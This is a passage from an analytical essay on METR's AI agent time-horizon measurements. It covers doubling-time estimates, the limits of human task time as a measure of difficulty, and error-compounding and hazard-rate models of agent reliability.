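Benchmarks that report only a percentage also show progress less clearly as scores approach 100%, because faulty tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can resolve real issues from open-source software projects. According to a commenter on tdo's post, the best score rose from about 64% when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 to 75% that August, while AI 2027 had predicted 85% by the end of that month. Work that passes is not always good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that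 the maintainers of such projects rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

### Why the trend is firmer than any one figure

The growth rate is easier to estimate than a single model's horizon because the horizons span such a wide range. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 came out about 35 months apart, and their estimated horizons are 3.5 minutes and 12 hours. That increase is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. The doubling time would be 5.4 months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 5.3 hours, and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours. The horizon is uncertain by a factor of 12, but this changes the doubling time by a factor of less than two. METR's own trend uses more models, so it depends even less on any one of them.

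The doubling time does depend on the period and the task suite:

| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 suite (95% range) | Doubling time, January 2026 suite (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using older figures for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. Trends fitted to shorter periods rest on fewer models, so a single surprising result affects them more. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Growth had sped up, but it fell short of the jump to an eight-hour horizon that some had argued larger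 training runs might produce.

Other tests offer some support for an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration in three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI did not find one on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, but had only about a year of results on that test from before the newer reasoning models. The acceleration may therefore be real but not extend to all kinds of work.

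Each doubling of task length may not represent the same gain in ability, because difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks on Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve. Models moved through that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the doubling time had stayed the same after that, the underlying ability would have had to grow faster than before.

The shape of the trend matters most for forecasts. METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because growth has not slowed and the data therefore can't determine where the ceiling would be. In Moss's later analysis, four growth curves fitted about equally well, which is a reason not to project even a well-measured trend very far.

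Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly such a projection can go wrong. On 14 January, when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher in case growth had sped up.

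Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. By early March, Cotra, a METR researcher, thought it no longer plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that their horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The January median implied that the horizon would double about every six months, but to go from 12 hours to 100 it would have to double about every three and a half months. Cotra expected this much faster growth because of one new model, whose estimate had a very wide range, but also cited agents that had completed some very precisely specified software projects that would take people weeks or months.

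### The November 2026 update

The update of 20 November 2026 introduced the longer and more open-ended tasks. For that update, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research.

According to Faisal, who cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have a horizon of about a working week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which makes a week about 39 hours. That is close to the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess, although both comparisons are rough because the task suite changed.

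A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the January suite's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. The reported rate shows no slowdown yet. Newsroom America says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was seven months. Four months is closer to the January suite's result for models since 2023, so the press reports make the latest rate look more like the original trend than it is.

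Growth during 2026 should be treated with caution because the task suite changed. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 39-hour week takes 1.7 doublings. When METR last changed its tasks, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same. If the newest suite had the same effect, it would account for more than a third of the apparent growth between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Only testing both models on the same tasks would show how much of that growth came from a better model and how much from the new suite.

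The human times are also less certain because, according to Faisal, most of those in the new suite are estimates. Cost is one likely reason, since a single week-long attempt would cost about $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses at METR's 2025 rates of pay. If expert estimates of week-long tasks can be wrong by the factor of four that Barry suggested for the earlier suite, a task estimated at 39 hours could take from about ten hours to nearly a month of full-time work.

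Capabilities "are getting harder to measure", as the title of the update puts it. Long tasks are expensive to build and time, and the best models soon pass them. Much of the work that models still do badly cannot be checked automatically. METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, calls tasks that depend on judgement "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR included only a few of these tasks, too few to forecast how fast models will improve at them.

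A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian recommended that readers interpret time horizons alongside plots that test how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics with their results.

### Mistakes in reading time horizons

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls METR's chart a Rorschach test. Optimists use it to argue that machines will soon match people at most work, and some chief executives have changed their companies' strategy because they believe AI could replace whole departments. In the January 2026 note on the method's limits, Kwa explained which conclusions the figures do not support.

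Kwa had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Even so, Kwa saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

A ten-hour horizon also does not mean that people can hand an agent any task shorter than ten hours. When mistakes are serious and hard to spot, an agent may need to succeed more than 98% of the time to be worth using. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 reaches 98% only for tasks of about one minute. That estimate is unreliable because a few odd failures can flatten the curve, but it illustrates how little one can infer about high reliability from a 50% horizon.

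Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but it has not measured them.

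Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work an agent can automate. Kwa expects that an agent with a longer horizon might need half as many interventions, but would fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. To work out how much time an agent saves, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing parts of the work themselves.

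The figures also apply only to a particular kind of task. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for METR's software tasks. Even within software, longer tasks are not always harder for AI. OpenAI found no correlation between models' success rates and the prices of jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance work, even though prices should roughly reflect how long the jobs take engineers. Kwa could not explain the result.

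Kwa still stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, and by its projection of a one-month horizon in 2030. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the first model with a one-month horizon would come about seven and a half months after the first with a one-week horizon, probably in 2027. But Kwa warns that it is unclear what such a long horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A person on a three-year project gets feedback from a manager, but METR had no tasks in which an agent and a person exchange messages during the work. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an agent can do the work with a manager's usual guidance, or that it can do the whole job alone.

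## Checking whether longer tasks need more planning

Success on an eight-hour task is evidence of planning only if the task has stages that depend on one another, as debugging a complex system does. But a task can also take people that long because it is repetitive, needs rare knowledge or involves code they have never seen.

Repetitive work takes a person longer as the number of edits grows, but the same plan works for every edit, and an agent may be able to make them all with one command. A task can also take longer because it requires rare knowledge. For example, the eight-hour task of speeding up a trading program involves writing code for a graphics processor, which many good engineers have never done. A model that learned the technique in training can skip the hours a person would spend looking it up.

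Learning unfamiliar code can take longer than the repair. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's time labels are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. Four tasks labeled as taking under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two labeled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours, within that range. Six tasks is a very small sample, but the result suggests that learning the code adds a roughly fixed amount of time, which would matter less for the longest tasks.

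### Two repairs of similar length

The time a person needs for a task can reveal little about it, as two of the issues that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's own code show. In one, a stage of a data pipeline crashed because it tried to save a chart in a folder that did not exist. The other required adding simple comments to ten files. Maintainers graded each solution from 0 to 1, and a grade of 0.75 or more meant they could accept it.

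| | Missing folder | Comments in ten files |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's time | 5 min | 5 min |
| Contractor's time | 81 min | 93 min |
| GPT-4o, average score | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average score | 0.45 | 0 |
| o1, average score | 0.88 | 0 |

Neither task seems to need much planning, since a maintainer could finish either in five minutes. To repair the pipeline, an agent has to trace an error message to its cause and add the missing step, so success shows that it can navigate unfamiliar code. The comments require more edits, but the files can be edited in any order, so success would mainly show thoroughness and an understanding of the code. Failure on them is not good evidence of poor planning either. Kwa and colleagues thought that the models knew the tools well but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase, whereas the contractors often had to look up the tools.

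Another issue in the same code took a maintainer 235 minutes. Unfamiliarity with the code cannot explain that time, so this issue is a better one to check for dependent stages. All three models scored zero on it.

A change to a task can also make it take longer for people but easier for an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of reports, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without that misleading clue, it searched more widely. The version that took people longer therefore did not test whether o1 could plan a longer piece of work.

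### Five questions about validity

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging whether a time horizon measures the ability that people take it to measure:

1. Do the tasks represent real work, so that solving them shows the intended ability?
2. Do one number for each AI's ability and one for each task's difficulty describe the results well?
3. Does human time have the same objective meaning for every task, and have researchers measured it well?
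4. Does human time predict how difficult a task is for AI?
5. Does the same proportional increase in human time bring the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes, and test only predictiveness (question 4) and comparability (question 5). For claims about planning, the assumptions matter at least as much as the tests. A single ability score cannot distinguish an agent that plans well from one that makes few slips. And the time a task takes humans does not measure the same thing across tasks if it mostly reflects unfamiliar code in one and dependent stages in another.

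In METR's suite, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of models' success. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across models. Nguyen and Fithian's plot of human time against estimated difficulty for AI also shows a strong relationship overall. These results are the strongest argument for using human time as a proxy. If the long tasks were merely repetitive, models that could do one part would probably manage the rest, and success would fall much less with length. The steep fall suggests that longer tasks contain something harder for models, and a plausible explanation is that they have more stages that depend on earlier ones.

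But we can't tell from the correlation what that something is. Longer tasks could also need rarer knowledge or give less feedback. Even after Kwa and colleagues accounted for how long tasks take people, tasks that were unexpectedly hard for one model tended to be hard for others, with an average correlation of 0.38. So some features other than length affect many models in the same way.

*BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' results to build a scale of task difficulty, then predicts human time from that scale. This could remove the need to time people on each new benchmark. However, the predicted times could not be used to independently test whether human time predicts difficulty, because they are calculated by assuming that it does.

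### The flat region and what lies beyond it

The relationship is much weaker between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To see why, suppose one model has a horizon of three minutes and another has one of 30. If 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than three-minute ones, the first model already has close to a 50% chance of success on both. A small improvement in its success rates would raise its horizon from three minutes to 30. That tenfold increase would be correct in terms of human time, but it would exaggerate how much the model had improved.

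Nguyen and Fithian do not establish why the curve is flat there. One possible reason is that instructions take up a large share of the time people spend on short tasks. Whatever the cause, progress through this range is weak evidence that models learned to handle more stages.

Above 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder with each doubling of the time they take humans, so a model whose time horizon grows from one hour to ten has improved substantially. But we can't attribute that improvement to planning without showing that the ten-hour tasks have longer chains of dependent stages than the one-hour tasks.

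The curve could bend again beyond 30 hours, where the suite ends. A 40-hour task may be only slightly harder for an agent than an eight-hour one if designers lengthen it by adding more features of the same kind, but far harder if a decision on the first day determines what will work on the fifth. Both versions would take a person the same time, so they would count equally towards a horizon of about a week.

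### Video, computer use and office work

The time a task takes people, or a proxy for that time, predicts models' success much less well in some other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. At the time, horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. METR's main analysis left out any benchmark where doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models, because a horizon is not very informative when length has little effect on success.

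Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only when videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. This does not show that the model could plan 16 hours of work. METR suspects that longer videos do not require more basic steps, because the questions stay about the same length.

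METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with notes on how much of each video was relevant. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. Video length is an imperfect measure of how long a task takes a person, who can skip through a recording, but the example shows that a task can be longer by some measure without having more stages.

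METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use than in software and reasoning, and poor perception may explain part of this gap. OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of failures on their benchmark, one of those METR used, to inaccurate mouse clicks. The estimate of the gap is also rough, because METR often had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer.

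*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a later version of that benchmark and a better test of multistage work. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. Its designers chose tasks that were difficult because their steps depend on each other, and rejected tasks that were long because they repeated steps or combined unrelated subtasks. In one task, an agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes what the claim should contain, so the agent has to revise what it has already done.

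The best agent in June 2026, using Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of those that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Yet the older Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The scoring is strict, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and the best agent earned 54.8% when partial work counted. Newer models may also do better. Even so, the gap between the two sets of tasks is too large to judge a task's difficulty for an agent only by how long it takes people.

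*OSWorld 2.0* attributes failures mainly to agents that lost track of constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped checks. Some of these are failures to revise a plan, and others are failures of memory or verification. They are much more relevant to the ability to plan and carry out multistage work than misplaced clicks, which no longer explain most failures.

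*InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures a task's length by counting the actions in a reference solution instead of the time a human needs. Across 120 tasks and eight models, the success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest within the same family. The researchers warn that this does not prove that length causes failure. An action count also doesn't distinguish ten independent actions from ten that depend on each other, so it is only a partial improvement on human time.

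The largest challenge to using human time as a measure of task difficulty comes from ordinary office and professional work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to over 6,000 kinds of labour-market task. Workers with experience in the occupation estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If the success rate was 60% for one task, the predicted rate for a task ten times as long was about 53%. It would have been about 34% with the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data. In 11 of 22 job families, they found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success.

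Their explanation for the curve includes a formula for the number of dependent steps, *N*, in a task that takes a person time *T*:

*N* = *N*₀ · *T*^*γ*

Here *N*₀ is a baseline for the type of work, and *γ* determines how fast the number of dependent steps increases with human time. A task ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps if *γ* is 1, but only 1.8 times as many if *γ* is 0.25. The slope of the success curve equals −*γ*/*σ*, where *σ* reflects the variation in how many steps a model can complete before a fatal mistake.

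The slope in the labour-market data is a quarter of the slope in METR's. If *σ* were the same in both, the number of dependent steps in the labour-market tasks would grow much more slowly with the time a person needs to do them. But nobody measured *σ* or counted the steps, so the flatter slope could also mean that failures on the labour-market tasks are less predictable. For the same reason, a steep slope on software tasks cannot by itself prove that they have more stages.

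The survey's format may also have removed the stages from the tasks. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or exchanging messages with anyone. A job that takes a person several days can lose most of the dependencies between its steps when condensed into a short written case. The workers' time estimates were also rough, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's slope.

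If the curve is flat, modest progress can look dramatic when measured by the horizon. Shifting such a curve up so that 60% success becomes 70% makes the horizon about 40 times longer. With the slope from METR's data, the same improvement would make it about 2.6 times longer. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates, though they found that horizons doubled every 2.7 months in their survey.

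### Messy tasks and the value of a plan

A task's length also does not measure how forgiving it is. Kwa and colleagues gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each of 16 "messiness" factors it had. These factors are features of real work that most benchmarks lack, such as irreversible mistakes, a limited resource, an environment that changes on its own, unclear scoring, and the need to coordinate with others in real time.

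The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because METR chose the factors partly for their likely effect on the models of the time. It may also differ for newer models.

Several of these factors make planning more valuable. An agent that can undo a mistake and try again can often use trial and error instead of planning, but if each attempt uses up a limited resource, it has to think about the order of its steps before acting. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, models had to work out a hidden function while gathering information about it sparingly. Kwa and colleagues saw these as examples of models struggling without clear feedback, but deciding in advance what to test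 also helps with such tasks. Very few tasks in the suite penalize a single mistake, so a model could reach a long horizon without being good at this kind of planning.

The total messiness score does not measure planning, however, because unclear scoring makes a task messier without adding any stages. The trend does give some support to inferring broader ability from longer horizons. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. But even the messier half was much tidier than a research project.

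### How to audit a task suite

An audit of METR's suite would need METR's cooperation, because most of the tasks are private. It could follow these steps:

1. **Choose the tasks.** Sample from every range of human time and include all the longest tasks, since they determine the newest models' horizons.
2. **Write a reference solution.** Ask a specialist to list the steps the task requires. An agent's log is a poor substitute, because it includes detours. In the run where an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner", Wang and colleagues counted 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent.
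3. **Mark the dependencies.** Link two steps if the later one needs a result that was not available at the start. Have a second specialist do this independently, then count the longest chain. Adding comments to ten files takes ten edits, but the edits do not form a chain of ten.
4. **Separate learning from doing.** Time a newcomer and someone who knows the code. A large difference means that much of the human time comes from unfamiliarity.
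5. **Mark where the plan must change.** Record any new information that arrives during the work, and any mistake that would be costly or impossible to undo.
6. **Compare the chains with human time and success.** Check whether longer tasks have longer chains. Then compare tasks of similar human time and required knowledge, to see whether agents fail more often when the chain is longer. If the chains do not grow with human time, a longer horizon is not evidence that an agent can handle more stages. If they grow but make no difference to success, something else is making the long tasks hard.

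## Separating planning from reliable execution

Fewer slips per step can lengthen an agent's time horizon a hundredfold, even if its plans are no better than before.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent already has the right plan for a task of *n* steps, completes each step correctly with the same independent probability *p*, and fails the task if it makes a single mistake. Its chance of success is then *p*^*n*. That chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps if the agent is 99% reliable per step, and after about 693 steps if it is 99.9% reliable. The more reliable agent can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, without planning any better, because it makes a tenth as many mistakes per step.

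Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

They point out that horizons can keep doubling while accuracy on single steps barely seems to improve:

| Steps at which success falls to 50% | Reliability needed per step |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.31% |
| 200 | 99.65% |
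| 400 | 99.83% |
| 800 | 99.91% |

Each doubling of the horizon requires about half as large a gain in per-step reliability as the one before. On a test of single steps, progress would therefore appear to slow almost to a halt while the horizon grew eightfold.

Repairing errors works as well as avoiding them. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of its mistakes has a fatal error on 0.1% of steps, so it also reaches 693 steps. If it makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps and fixes 90% of them, it reaches about 6,930. This assumes that repairs require no extra work and cause no new errors.

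On METR's January 2026 suite, the longest 50% horizon grew about 200-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If each model made fatal errors at a constant rate, the chance of one per minute of human work would have fallen from about 18% to 0.1%. Fewer mistakes and more repairs could account for all of this growth, but so could better planning, because an agent that finds a route with half as many steps doubles its horizon without becoming more reliable per step.

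### The half-life model and its successors

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied the same reasoning to METR's data. Ord measured length in human time instead of steps and assumed a constant hazard rate. In other words, an agent that has made no fatal error so far has the same chance of making one in the next minute of human work, however far it has come. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is then:

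success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the agent's half-life, which is its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

For an agent with a half-life of 12 hours, a three-hour task is a quarter of a half-life, so the agent has an 84% chance of success. A 48-hour task is four half-lives, so the chance falls to 6%. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 half-lives, or 3.9 hours for this agent.

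Ord argued that if this simple model fits, long tasks are probably chains of subtasks that an agent must get right one after another, and agents are probably poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model initially seemed to fit well. Ord judged from METR's published charts that the half-life curve did roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard rate in a blog post by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. In terms of the 50% horizon, its formula is:

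success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

If *κ* is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if *κ* is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found that *κ* was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model, which led Ord to accept the result within weeks in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people.

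The constant-hazard model therefore fits worst. The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well. Each fitted better for seven of the AI models Hamilton compared, and an analysis of all the AI models together slightly favoured the logistic. The three curves below all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The Weibull curve uses *κ* = 0.6, which Ord gives as typical of AI agents, and the logistic curve has a slope of 0.6.

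| Human time | Half-life | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| 3 hours | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| **80% horizon** | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| **99% horizon** | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 3.6 minutes |

The Weibull and logistic curves agree well at intermediate success rates but not at very high ones. Ord estimates that the Weibull curve fitted to METR's data gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and concludes that nobody knows which is right.

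The low human value of *κ* means that people's hazard rate falls during a task. Hamilton reads this as a sign that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. If agents' hazard rates also fell, that would suggest that success depends a lot on early planning choices, such as how to approach the problem.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the curves can't support this reading, because they compare short tasks with different, longer tasks and never follow the hazard within a single task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks at each length and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would be 75% on one-hour tasks, 52% on four-hour tasks and 47% on eight-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 75% at one hour would give only 10% at eight hours, so the hazard seems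 to fall steeply even though it is constant within every task. By four hours, the agent passes few of the tasks with the one-hour half-life, so its overall success rate has little further to fall.

Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that it applies to any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which includes most of METR's curves. Such a curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because METR's human results combine people with different levels of skill.

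### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving a model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary in which each five-letter English word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan was a word named in each turn, which told the model which number to look up and add to a running total. The model then reported the new total. It could fail only by looking up the wrong number, adding incorrectly or losing track of the total.

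The first tests used open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would produce that result if the model got about 95% of steps right, but its accuracy on the first step was well above that, so it must have become less accurate as it went on.

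Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even though they had no better plan and extra knowledge could not help them. This is direct experimental evidence that better execution alone can lengthen the tasks models can complete.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. Even with a flawless record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a longer text alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers added errors to the record. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the record was flawless, but they too did worse when it contained errors that appeared to be their own. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation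 is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

The simple formula for compounding errors assumes that steps are independent, so self-conditioning makes it overestimate success on long tasks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also found that models were more likely to make an error immediately after another error in tasks that required them to track a changing state.

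Earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong as when all were right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Telling models to check their previous totals was much less effective. It helped some models at first, but the checks filled the context window and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

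Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. The reasoning models did much better:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
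| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 2,000. Better execution may therefore explain much of reasoning models' longer horizons. But the task is very artificial. An agent with tools could add up the numbers with a few lines of code, and Sinha and colleagues say improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world work.

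All of these models date from 2025. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) followed up the work with Qwen3 models of the same sizes. Serval found that a model could reliably keep count of its steps if it wrote the count down, whereas models in an earlier test with 196 dependent tool calls lost their place when they had to infer it. So a simple change to how an agent keeps records can prevent some execution errors. But these results do not establish how well the frontier models of 2026, whose horizons have reached about a week, execute a supplied plan.

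Zhao's experiments, from November 2026, also used small open models. Each task was a chain of calculations in which the next number is the previous one multiplied by a given number, plus another given number. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, received the formula and all the numbers it needed. It attempted 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48 steps. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions, but the model got all 24 right in 87% of attempts at the shorter version and 72% of attempts at the longer one.

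Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the same problem with chains of 48 and 96 steps, where the gap was 32 percentage points. A longer task can therefore make each step harder to carry out, even if it requires no more planning. If METR's longer tasks also come with longer instructions or more files, this may explain part of the drop in success on them.

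### Agreement between repeated runs

If most failures came from random slips that were equally likely in all tasks of the same length, an agent would often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Such mixed results are much rarer than expected in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all passed or all failed for 83% of agent-task pairs. Their baseline curve, which predicts success only from how long a task takes humans, implied about 60% if the runs were independent.

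Even 60% is less surprising than it may sound, because an agent that passes a task 95% of the time will pass all six attempts in 74% of cases, and many of METR's tasks are far easier or far harder than that for a given agent. The results are most informative for tasks near the agent's horizon, because six attempts with a 50% chance of success each would all end the same way only 3% of the time.

Failure therefore depends largely on the task. This is strong evidence against a model in which an agent has the same error rate for every minute of human work. It is weaker evidence against the idea that failures are random slips, because the rate of slips could differ between tasks. In the earlier example, the agent had a half-life of one hour on some tasks and 100 hours on others. On four-hour tasks, it would succeed 6% of the time on the first kind and 97% on the second. Six attempts at the same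 task would all succeed or all fail about 76% of the time, even though the agent passes about half of all four-hour tasks and every failure is a matter of chance.

It is still unclear why one task is so much harder for an agent than another that takes people just as long. The agent may fail every attempt because it never thinks of a workable plan, but it may also lack a crucial fact, or keep misreading an instruction or misusing a tool. A faulty verifier would also make every attempt fail. Agreement between runs can show which tasks are worth investigating, but not why the attempts failed.

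The agreement could also have a technical cause, such as a fault that affected a whole batch of runs. Zhao found no sign that runs METR had started together agreed more than runs from different batches, although this comparison would often have missed a modest effect.

Zhao also used repeated runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If passing the one-hour task twice is easier, the hazard must rise with length. On METR's 228-task suite, nine of the ten most capable models in the analysis showed a statistically significant rise, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord inferred. But none of the ten showed a significant rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

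This estimate also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. In Zhao's own experiments with chains of calculations, the opening steps were harder when the task was longer. Nobody can tell whether the hazard rises or falls during METR's tasks until evaluators record whether agents are still on course at fixed points.

### Testing planning with easy execution

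Classical planning problems come closest to testing planning alone. The model receives a complete description of a small world, the allowed actions and a goal, and has to list actions that would reach the goal. A program can check the list, so the model doesn't have to carry them out. In Sokoban, for example, a player has to push boxes onto marked squares, and pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

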